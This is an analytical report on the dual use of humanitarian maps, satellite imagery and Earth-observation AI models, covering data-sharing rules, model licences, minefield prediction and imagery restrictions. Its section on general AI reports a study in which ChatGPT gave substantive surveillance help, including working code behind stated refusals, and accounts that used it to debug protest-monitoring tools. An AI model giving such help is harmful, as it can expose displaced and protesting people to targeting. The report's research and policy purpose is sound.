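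Finished maps spread the same way. In 2024 the Overture Maps Foundation, founded by Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom, added nearly a billion of Google's building outlines to its open map, according to Geo Week News' *Overture Maps Foundation adds Google Open Buildings data*. Overture's *Data Takedown* warns people who request removal of data that the foundation may be unable to retrieve copies held elsewhere.

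The owner of a query service can refuse users, limit the area they search and close their accounts. But the owner cannot take back answers already given, and a user who collects enough of them may be able to train a similar model. The service also creates a sensitive log of searches. If an aid group checks the same valley every day, the log could show where it plans to work.

### OCHA's guidelines and data exchange

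Whether non-personal data are sensitive depends on the setting, under both OCHA's data responsibility guidelines and the common guidance for the whole aid system. OCHA treats a hospital's location, for example, as sensitive in a war but not in a natural disaster. OCHA revised its guidelines in 2025 and describes them as a minimum standard for its own data and for data that other agencies handle in activities it coordinates. A company or university that maps the same hospital on its own does not have to follow them.

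OCHA's Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX) has more concrete rules. Under the *HDX Terms of Service*, only approved organisations can upload data, but anyone can download public files without an account. The terms ban personal data, with a small exception for aid workers' contact details, and non-personal data that could put people at risk. But they generally allow "movement data and locations of affected people", so HDX could accept a map in one crisis and reject a similar one in another.

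OCHA uses large language models to scan public datasets for sensitive material, and a staff member also checks them. If either check finds a problem, OCHA blocks downloads of the file and contacts the contributor. It makes the file private after a month without a reply and deletes it after another month. OCHA immediately blocks downloads of any file that the contributor labels as microdata, such as individual households' survey answers, and then estimates the risk that someone could re-identify the respondents. HDX's guide for contributors gives the limit for this risk as 3%, while the Centre for Humanitarian Data has given 5% elsewhere.

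These checks suit surveys better than maps. HDX says it tries to keep out data that could identify a community and put it at risk, but that such data are harder to spot. A map of tents would not normally carry the microdata label, so a dangerous one could apparently stay online until a reviewer noticed it. Another weakness is that an inactive organisation's public datasets remain available for download after OCHA closes its account, even though the staff who understood the risks may have left.

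HDX has a feature called HDX Connect for data that should not be public. The site shows a description of the dataset, registered users can ask for a copy, and the contributor decides whether to send one. This leaves the choice to the organisation that probably knows the data best. But a small charity may be unable to check whether someone who claims to be a researcher works for a ministry. The data also do not pass through HDX, so OCHA does not see what the charity sends.

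### UNOSAT's public and restricted maps

UNOSAT publishes much of its work. Bellingcat's *UNOSAT Analyses*, a guide for investigators, explains that users can download an analysis as a printable map, a table or a file for mapping software. The mapping file is the easiest to combine with other data because it can give the coordinates of every damaged building. The guide lists "None" under ethical considerations, which is surprising because UNOSAT publishes damage maps of ongoing wars.

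UNOSAT also makes restricted products, which it gives to the organisation that requested them instead of posting them online. An aid agency can then use a sensitive map without making it public, but outsiders cannot check whether UNOSAT applies the same standard in every war. Once the agency has the map, keeping it safe depends on the agency's own security, and a government that cannot get it from UNOSAT may be able to demand it from the agency's local partner.

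### Google's and Meta's maps

Google's *Open Buildings* contains 1.8 billion building outlines across 58 million square kilometres. Its main safeguard is to omit sensitive areas, including conflict zones, "to protect at-risk populations". Anyone may use the published outlines under either of two open licences. Google does not release the satellite images used to make the outlines, though users can view them in Google Earth Pro.

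Google does not publish a list of the areas it left out or explain how it chose them. Its list of covered countries includes Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but not Myanmar, South Sudan, Mali or Libya. A listed country may still have gaps, and a country may be missing for reasons other than safety. Google ran its model for the current version in May 2023, a month after war broke out in Sudan, which shows how quickly a decision that an area is safe to include can go out of date. Leaving all of Sudan out of the next version would not remove the danger, because Google keeps every earlier version online.

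Leaving out a war zone also affects aid workers there, who may have no other recent map. A vaccination team usually cannot send a drone over a valley that is missing from the dataset, as a hostile army can. Google could help aid workers by giving the missing outlines to agencies it has vetted.

Meta releases its static population maps more freely than its movement data. It publishes the population density maps openly, including on the Humanitarian Data Exchange (HDX). Its crisis maps, which show how the number of Facebook users in an area changes after a disaster, have been available only to approved partners, such as aid groups and universities, that sign a data agreement. Meta also leaves out small counts and adds noise to the data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it published daily movement figures for everyone, but only for large areas such as districts. Stricter limits on movement data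 make sense because recent data could help an attacker follow people who are fleeing. But a static map can still reveal a camp, and Meta cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

### What OlmoEarth's licence forbids

Ai2 tries to restrict how people use its models after downloading them. It released the weights of *OlmoEarth-v1-Large* under the OlmoEarth Artifact License and says the model is intended for use in accordance with Ai2's general guidelines. Jimmy Guerrero, of the software company Voxel51, writes that the licence "bars military and extractive-industry use", which would include mining. He does not say whether it restricts surveillance.

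Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) forbid threatening violence, trying to infer people's race or ethnicity, and profiling individuals by protected characteristics, but they do not mention military use or surveillance. They would probably prohibit a program that labelled houses by their owners' ethnicity, but might allow one that marked every tent in a province, even if the user already knew who lived there. They also exempt work done only for scientific research. Ai2 wrote the guidelines more than a year before it released OlmoEarth, and the rules on spam and plagiarism are better suited to a chatbot than to a model of the Earth's surface.

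A ban on military use also doesn't cover everyone who might misuse such a model. An interior ministry could use it to find an informal refugee settlement and send the police, who are not usually part of the military. But a strict ban could stop an army's rescue unit from mapping a flood. Radiant Earth's *Terms of Service* for Radiant MLHub, a library of satellite training data, go further by forbidding users to "engage in wartime activities" with information from the library, as well as ruling out military end users. Read literally, the ban on wartime activities could apply to a charity that maps shelled houses.

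The different parts of OlmoEarth have different licences. The code has the same licence as the weights, but Ai2 released the training data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose if they give credit. Someone who wanted to avoid the military ban could write new code and train a new model on the data. Guerrero reports that training one medium-sized version took about 1,012 hours of work by graphics processors. If renting a processor costs $3 an hour:

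- 1,012 × $3 ≈ $3,000

The real cost would be higher, because writing and testing the code takes skilled work. Still, it would not stop an army.

When Ai2 introduced an earlier set of licences, it acknowledged "the technical difficulty of enforcing license restrictions" and said it would rely mainly on community norms, with legal action in a supporting role. A licence can still deter those whom Ai2 could sue, such as a military contractor or a company that hosts models for others, but it would do little to deter a militia, or an army whose own courts would never hear the case.

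### OpenStreetMap in wartime Ukraine

Volunteers edit OpenStreetMap, so a community can limit what goes into the map, though it cannot choose who uses it. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian mappers asked people everywhere to temporarily stop mapping Ukraine because new details could help the invaders. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises volunteers to map disaster areas, respected the request.

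The existing map stayed online after the request. Anyone, including an army, could still download Ukraine's roads and buildings, and OpenStreetMap's licence does not forbid military use. Volunteers can undo an unwanted edit, and the project's Data Working Group can block an account or hide an old version of an object, but they cannot change or delete copies made before then.

Other publishers could also release what the mappers held back. UNOSAT published damage maps of Ukrainian towns, which Dietrich and colleagues later used to train their radar tool. IASC's *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2021), the first edition of the aid system's common guidance, argues that no organisation can solve these problems alone because humanitarian data are interconnected. But the mappers' restraint may still have been worthwhile, because local people know which bridge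 has collapsed or where a new checkpoint stands, and a satellite analyst may take days to notice.

| Release | Recipient | Conditions | Exclusions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDX public files | Anyone | Contributor's licence | Personal data and other sensitive data | OCHA reviews, blocks and deletes files |
| HDX Connect | Registered users whom the contributor approves | Contributor's terms | Contributor decides | Contributor can refuse a request |
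| UNOSAT public maps | Anyone | No account needed | Restricted products | UNOSAT chooses what to post |
| UNOSAT restricted products | Organisation that requested them | No public release | General public | Depends on the recipient |
| Google Open Buildings | Anyone | Either of two open licences | Conflict zones and other sensitive areas | Google can leave areas out of new versions |
| Meta population maps | Anyone | Credit to Meta | Live movement data | Very little after download |
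| Meta crisis maps | Approved partners | Signed agreement | Small counts | Meta can end access |
| OlmoEarth weights | Anyone | Licence and general guidelines | Military and extractive-industry use, according to Guerrero | Legal action, if Ai2 learns of a breach |
| OpenStreetMap in Ukraine | Anyone | Open licence | New wartime edits, at local mappers' request | Volunteers undo edits and block accounts |

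### A model that predicts minefields

*Desk-AId* (Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates where landmines are likely to be, so that clearance teams know where to look first. Its developers, from the technology company NEC, the University of Mannheim and the ICRC, had to consider dual use because the map could help an army as well as save lives. They trained the model on 12,098 recorded hazard areas in Afghanistan, along with data on buildings, roads, rivers, terrain and past fighting.

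An early version of the model had an F1 score of 0.9 when the unmined test points came from all over the country. For points within 50 to 5,000 metres of a known minefield, the score fell to 0.49–0.57. Training on harder examples helped, but the model remained weak in unfamiliar places. In a remote area left out of the training data, the best of the simpler models scored 0.64 at ranking mined points above unmined ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A good score for a whole country can therefore be a poor guide to the model's accuracy in one valley, for clearance teams and armies alike.

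Cirillo and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse such a system for military operations and write that "there is no procedure in place to avoid vicious usage". They are more candid than Sirko and colleagues, who mentioned malicious use of building maps without saying what it might be. In response to the risk, Cirillo and colleagues keep talking to aid groups and attend workshops on mine clearance, where they can explain the system's purpose and hear about possible misuse. But people at these workshops focus mostly on clearing mines, so they may not be the best judges of what a hostile army would do. Talking to them also doesn't stop such an army from copying the method.

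The paper does not explain who may have the data or the predictions. Its data availability statement still has blanks for the repository's name and address. The model works at a scale of 50 metres or more, which limits how precisely it can locate a mine, but the team chose this scale for practical reasons and does not present it as a safeguard. The system is also designed to move easily to other countries, using data available almost everywhere.

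Gated access would be a reasonable compromise, but choosing the recipients would be hard. The obvious recipient is a national mine-clearance authority, but Afghanistan's has answered to the Taliban since 2021. Withholding minefield predictions from it could leave farmers and children in danger. Secrecy needs a strong justification here because landmines killed or injured more than 7,000 people worldwide in 2020, according to figures that Cirillo and colleagues cite. The army that laid a minefield may also have its own records, in which case the predictions would mostly help its enemies and nearby residents.

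### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open release argue that powerful states do not need these models because they have their own satellites, drones and analysts. Most aid groups have none of these. Fortune's *Inside the new open-source AI that helps anyone track a changing planet* (2025) reports that this kind of analysis used to need huge datasets, large budgets and specialist skills that most non-profits and public agencies lack. Closed services from big companies help only those who can get access and know how to use them. Releasing an open model is the better choice if it helps a charity find a flooded village without giving an army anything new.

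Critics reply that some hostile states and armed groups are less well equipped. A poor government, a provincial police force or a militia may lack analysts for the same reasons a charity does. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that debates about the dual use of general AI models have focused too much on hypothetical help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which has drawn attention away from surveillance and target selection, where militaries already use AI and mistakes can kill civilians. Critics add that a finished map helps even a well-equipped army, because its analysts can work on something else.

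Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) says that an open model is enough for organisations with strong engineering teams, but that most environmental organisations lack them. An army is more likely to have such a team than a small charity is. The weights alone may therefore be most useful to some of the people the licence is meant to exclude, while charities benefit more from the hosted service Ai2 built around the weights. Ai2 can also control access to that service. This is a good argument for putting the most sensitive tools behind accounts, as long as poor organisations can get an account quickly and for free.

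Open release also has benefits that a hosted service cannot fully replace. Outside researchers can test published weights and discover, for example, that a model misses grass huts. An aid agency can keep using the weights if the owner runs out of money or cuts off its access. Gated access for independent testers would preserve some outside testing, but the owner would decide who could do it.

### What a release adds

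The two sides often talk past each other because they have different attackers in mind. The useful measure is a release's marginal contribution, which is what it adds to what a particular attacker already has:

- marginal contribution = what the attacker can do with the release − what the attacker could do without it

Suppose a militia wants to find displaced people in a province of 10,000 square kilometres. It has recent satellite images and one analyst, who can search 20 square kilometres an hour by eye. A published model runs at the speed that Quinn and colleagues measured, 18 seconds per square kilometre:

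- by eye: 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 hours
- with the model: 10,000 × 18 seconds = 50 hours

The model saves the militia 450 hours, less the time it takes to check the results. A finished, current map would save nearly all 500 hours. The militia needs images to use the model, but not to use the map. An army that already has a good map of the province gains little from either.

A publisher can apply the same reasoning to the benefits. If the five agencies working in the province would get the map on request anyway, the only added benefit of publishing it comes from what other people could do with it. Those people might include a local charity left off the access list, or displaced people who could use the map to show that an agency had missed their camp. Gated access works best when the publisher knows who needs the data, which is often least clear at the start of a crisis.

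A release's marginal contribution is hard to estimate because publishers rarely know what an attacker already has. Publishers can also use a small marginal contribution as an excuse. If ten organisations each publish one layer of a map because each thinks its own layer adds little, the combined layers may still give a militia something it could not have made. The first to publish has the greatest responsibility, because every later publisher can truthfully say that much of the information is already public.

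### When general AI can help to build a substitute

A hostile state that cannot get a specialised model may be able to ask a general AI system for help building one. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* tested how readily ChatGPT would help with surveillance. Between March and May 2026, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University used its public website to send requests in areas such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing surveillance code, and read every answer. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain-language requests (60%). Some answers included detailed instructions or working code alongside a stated refusal.

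Hussain and Vincent designed the 55 requests to explore what the system would produce, not to represent what users normally ask, so the 60% applies only to those requests. Most were for a single paragraph, which is far less than a working system. The study shows that refusals are an unreliable barrier, but it doesn't show how quickly a militia could build a tent detector with ChatGPT's help.

The study also cites some evidence from real use, a report by OpenAI that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to China in February 2025. Their users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights protests and was meant to pass the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could stop them because they were using its service rather than running a downloaded model on their own computers.

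General AI systems weaken the case for withholding code because they can help users rewrite it. They probably weaken the case for withholding weights too, since they can help users train a new model, and researchers such as Gao have already published code for finding buildings in refugee camps. Withholding labels offers a little more protection, but that protection is also shrinking. Ahn and colleagues, for example, needed few new labels because they used a general image model to improve their rough outlines.

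A chatbot cannot supply a sharp image of a closed border area taken yesterday, the name of the group that moved into a new camp last week, or a register of the camp's residents, unless someone has given it access. Withholding recent maps and records therefore still helps, even against an attacker who can build any model. Withholding weights mainly delays attackers, and the length of the delay depends on the attacker. A few weeks' delay could give a refugee convoy time to cross a border, but would matter little for a camp that will stand for ten years.

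Before releasing a model, a publisher could measure how long withholding the weights would delay a hostile state. It could ask a small team with ordinary programming skills to match the model's results using only public data and general AI tools. If the team succeeded in two days, keeping the weights secret would protect very few people and mostly inconvenience aid groups. If it failed after three months because it lacked good labels, the labels would need more protection than the weights.

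## Controls on satellite imagery and analysis software

A detection model cannot find a new camp without a recent image, and far fewer organisations can take such images than can copy a model's weights. Governments can therefore try to control the images even when they cannot control the models. They can license satellites, limit image resolution, delay the release of images, block sales to certain customers or punish suppliers. Governments designed most of these measures to protect soldiers and states, but they also affect aid agencies and journalists, who buy images from the same companies.

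### Operating licences

Anyone who runs a private imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence from the Department of Commerce. Under rules that took effect in July 2020, the department sorts satellites by whether customers can buy similar images elsewhere. If foreign companies sell them, the licence has few conditions. If only American companies sell them, the government can order the operator to temporarily stop taking or selling images of an area, a power known as shutter control. If no other company sells them, the operator may also face temporary limits, for example on resolution. Joe Morrison of the radar satellite company Umbra told the space news outlet Payload that in August 2023 the regulator lifted all resolution limits except the one for Israel.

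The US licensing system for satellite imagery is based on competition and national security, with little regard for the people in the images. It requires licensed companies to offer a government images of its own territory on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids the sale. This requirement comes from 1986 UN principles meant to keep foreign satellite owners from knowing more about a country than its own government did. But a government could also use it to get images that help locate a minority hiding within its borders.

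Germany's 2007 law is better suited to preventing this. Operators of the most capable German satellites must check each request for images, considering how much the image shows, which area it covers, how recent it is and who wants it. An army's request for recent images of a refugee camp could fail this check. However, the law exists to protect Germany's security and foreign relations, so it would protect refugees only if German officials saw their safety as part of that.

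### The limit on images of Israel

In 1996 Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which allows US agencies to license satellite images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than images available from commercial sources. Officials take "commercial sources" to mean foreign ones. From 1998 the resolution limit was two metres for every type of instrument, according to Brothers (2020), a briefing for the regulator's advisory committee. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR (2023) that the restriction doesn't apply even to US territory.

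The Department of Commerce (2020) relaxed the limit to 0.4 metres after finding that several foreign sources readily sold images of Israel that sharp. The new limit covers old images as well as new ones. For a tent of four metres by five, the change makes a large difference:

- at 2 metres: 20 ÷ (2 × 2) = 5 pixels
- at 0.4 metres: 20 ÷ (0.4 × 0.4) = 125 pixels

A model could hardly tell five pixels from a rock or a parked van, but it could outline a shape of 125 pixels.

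The old limit hindered researchers, among others. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, describes a campaign to change it by two archaeologists whose project records endangered sites. Al-Shabaka's *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel* criticises the lack of clear images of Palestinian areas too for two decades, and the contradictory interpretations of which places the amendment covers. UNOSAT's 2025 damage map of Gaza used some images at 30-centimetre resolution, finer than the current limit. Either the limit did not apply to Gaza, or those images came from a foreign satellite.

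### Ukraine in March 2025

The US government buys commercial satellite images in bulk and shares them with allies through an online portal. In March 2025, after President Trump paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency suspended Ukraine's access to the portal (Breaking Defense, *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025). A Ukrainian military source told Seyler (2025) that the country's forces lost access on 6 March. Users reported that access was returning on 12 March, a day after US-Ukrainian talks ended the wider pause (Euromaidan Press, *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*).

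The suspension affected Ukrainian users of the portal. Companies could still photograph Ukraine, and Maxar, one of the main suppliers, said in AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025) that nothing had changed for its other customers. An aid group or newspaper that bought its own images would not have lost them. The case shows that refusing a customer who depends on a single account can take effect within a day, and that a supplier's government can quickly change whom it considers a friend. This matters to any aid agency that gets its images free from a state.

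### Gaza and the war with Iran

Companies can also restrict images without a public order. Semafor, a news site, reported in November 2023 that Planet had restricted its images of Gaza for many customers, including news organisations. UNOSAT still obtained enough images that month to map the damage.

Planet's limits during the 2026 war with Iran went much further. On 6 March, six days after the war began, it delayed new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, and it soon extended the delay to two weeks for the Middle East. Shakil (2026) reported that on 4 April Planet announced it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely, because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so. The hold also covered images taken since 9 March. Planet would make exceptions only for "urgent, mission-critical requirements" or in the public interest, according to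 *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*.

KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, stresses that the US government asked the companies rather than ordering them. The government is their biggest customer, so its request is hard to refuse, and it leaves no formal order for anyone to challenge in court. The government also avoided a formal order in 2001, when it bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial images of Afghanistan, which kept them from the press.

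News organisations lost one of their few ways to check reports of strikes in places that reporters could not safely reach (TheWrap, *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*). Planet restored its Middle East images in early July (SatNews, *Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026), but by November it was limiting them again at the government's request. The newer limits also cover Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess damage to civilian areas (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026). *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it is harder for investigators to tell what kind of building a strike destroyed and which weapon did it, and for aid groups to assess the needs of displaced people and the safety of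 their camps. Planet's competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, had introduced similar limits earlier and attributed them to its own policies.

US officials fear that Iran could use commercial satellite images to find and attack American troops. That is a good reason to delay images of a base by a few days, but a weaker one to withhold images of Gaza and Lebanon, where the restrictions cover areas with no official US presence. Abdel-Ghani also notes that satellite images had shown US strikes hitting schools and homes in Iran, and more damage to American bases than the government had admitted. The government therefore had a second motive for the restrictions, though this does not prove that the motive influenced its decision.

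Free images have also been delayed. The European Union's Copernicus programme normally posts its Sentinel images online within hours, but in October 2026 Bellingcat reported that since March, images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had appeared more than 24 hours late. AFP's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026) reports that the European Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which areas they covered. In July the EU had published a decision to delay images of the Gulf of Oman at the United States' request, but it declared that decision void two weeks later. Aid workers who are not told of a delay may assume that the satellite has not passed or that clouds hid the ground.

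| Case | Restriction | Who lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, since 1998 | Nothing sharper than 2 metres from US companies; 0.4 metres since 2020 | All their customers, including researchers |
| Gaza, 2023 | Limits by Planet | Many customers, including news organisations |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Suspension from a US government portal for about six days | Ukrainian portal users, including the military |
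| Middle East, 2026 | Delays and then indefinite holds by Planet; limits by Vantor | Journalists, researchers and aid groups without an exemption |
| Copernicus, 2026 | Delay of more than 24 hours | All public users, until release |

The effect of image delays on humanitarian models depends on how recent the images must be. Dietrich and colleagues' radar tool for mapping war damage uses three months of Sentinel images at a time, so a one-day delay hardly matters. The fire detector that Atwal and colleagues tested in Sudan needs Planet's near-daily images and would be useless as a warning system under a two-week delay. Teams searching for survivors might qualify for Planet's exception for urgent needs, but they would have to wait for the company's decision.

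### The US rule on training software

The United States has also tried to control the software that analyses images. An export rule of January 2020, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), required a licence to send certain programs to any country except Canada. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, said such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The rule covered programs specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition network, to analyse geospatial images. A program also had to do all of the following:

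- let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, in a graphical interface to produce positive and negative examples
- make the positive examples more alike by standardising their size, colour and rotation
- train the network on the positive and negative examples
- find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples

The rule described software similar to humanitarian tools, because building a settlement detection model also starts with marking houses in images to train a detector. But it covered only programs that had all of these features. Quinn and colleagues, for example, rotated their training tiles to make them more varied, while the rule described software that removes such variation. PulseSatellite lets analysts correct tiles and retrain a model on screen, but it would need the other features as well to be covered. Segment Anything, which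 Gao adapted to find buildings in refugee camps, is built on a transformer, a newer type of network that the rule did not mention.

The rule also did not cover satellite images, finished maps or trained weights on their own. US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download freely, so the rule would not have covered most of the research code that a hostile state could use. It mattered more to companies with private code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned them that they would need a licence even to show the source code to most foreign employees in the United States.

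The control was temporary and has almost certainly lapsed. It could last one year, with two one-year extensions. A further extension would have required a senior official's published finding that it served the national interest. The second extension, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), kept the control in force until 6 January 2023 because the pandemic had delayed talks in which the United States sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. In June 2026 the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gave the 2023 date and had not changed since January 2022.

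The regulation's table evidently keeps expired entries, since it still lists an epoxy system whose control was due to end in 2016. The software's continued listing therefore doesn't show that its control still applies. Once the control lapses, the software falls into a residual category called EAR99. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items abroad without a licence, unless the country is embargoed, the customer is banned or the use is prohibited.

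### The European clause on cyber-surveillance

Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers cyber-surveillance items that are not on the EU's ordinary control list. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if the authorities warn that it may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

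This is closer to the danger that refugees face than the US rule's list of software features, but its definition of cyber-surveillance is narrow. It covers only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people using data from information and telecommunication systems. A device that secretly intercepts phone signals fits this definition, but a model that finds tents in satellite images probably does not, because it detects structures and gets its data from a camera in orbit. A program that turns phone records into displacement totals is a closer case because it analyses telecommunication data, but its makers could argue that they designed it to count people, not to watch them.

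Article 9 of the regulation could fill some of this gap. It allows a member state to control other unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. A government could use it to stop a company from selling a camp-finding system to an army that was expelling refugees. The government would first have to know about the sale, and it could do little about a model that was already free to download.

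### What a hostile state can use instead

The value of any control, like the risk of releasing a model, depends on how much difference it makes to what an attacker can do. Some attackers would lose very little because they have their own imaging satellites, as Israel, Russia and Iran do. Iran was the stated reason for the 2026 restrictions, but Russia had launched a satellite for it in 2022, called Khayyam, which takes images with a resolution of about one metre. Khayyam can't photograph every place every day, so losing Planet's images could still leave Iran with gaps, although one clear image is enough to find a camp.

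Other states can buy images from foreign companies. A 2020 Department of Commerce review found that customers could get images of Israel sharper than two metres from foreign operators, foreign resellers and even resellers in the United States. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, said in December 2026 that China could easily supply images of the areas that American companies were withholding. The House Intelligence Committee has nonetheless asked for a plan to regulate the American industry more tightly.

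US sanctions suggest that armed groups have already found Chinese suppliers. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinese company Spacety, saying it had supplied radar images of places in Ukraine to the Russian firm Terra Tech to help the mercenary group Wagner in combat. In April 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of directly supporting Houthi attacks on US interests. Chang Guang called the accusation fabricated. The US had already sanctioned the company over alleged supplies to Wagner.

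The United States has not published the intelligence behind these accusations, which concern battlefields and ships rather than refugees. They are good evidence that it believes its rivals' companies will sell to armed groups, but weaker evidence about any particular sale. Terra Tech's alleged role also shows why refusing customers is difficult, since a supplier may see only an order from an ordinary-looking reseller and never learn who wants the image. Sanctions can make such business more expensive by cutting a company off from American banks and parts, but they cannot stop a satellite already in orbit from operating.

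The cheapest alternative is free Sentinel images, which can reveal a new settlement when a model combines enough of them. At one image every five days, and without clouds, collecting the 32 images that Sirko and colleagues' method needs takes about 160 days:

- without a delay: 32 × 5 = 160 days
- with a 24-hour delay: 160 + 1 = 161 days

The EU's delay would therefore make almost no difference to someone using this method to find a camp.

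Imagery controls are more effective against a poor militia with no foreign backer, or against anyone trying to follow people on the move. Planet's temporary delays were meant to protect soldiers, but they could have protected people who were fleeing. The indefinite holds are harder to justify on these grounds because they also withhold images too old to help an attacker but still useful to aid workers and investigators. A fixed delay for the public, with immediate access for aid agencies vetted before a crisis, would keep most of the protection while hindering aid work less. The vetted agencies would have to include critics of the governments at war, because otherwise the company's largest customer would again decide who could see the damage.
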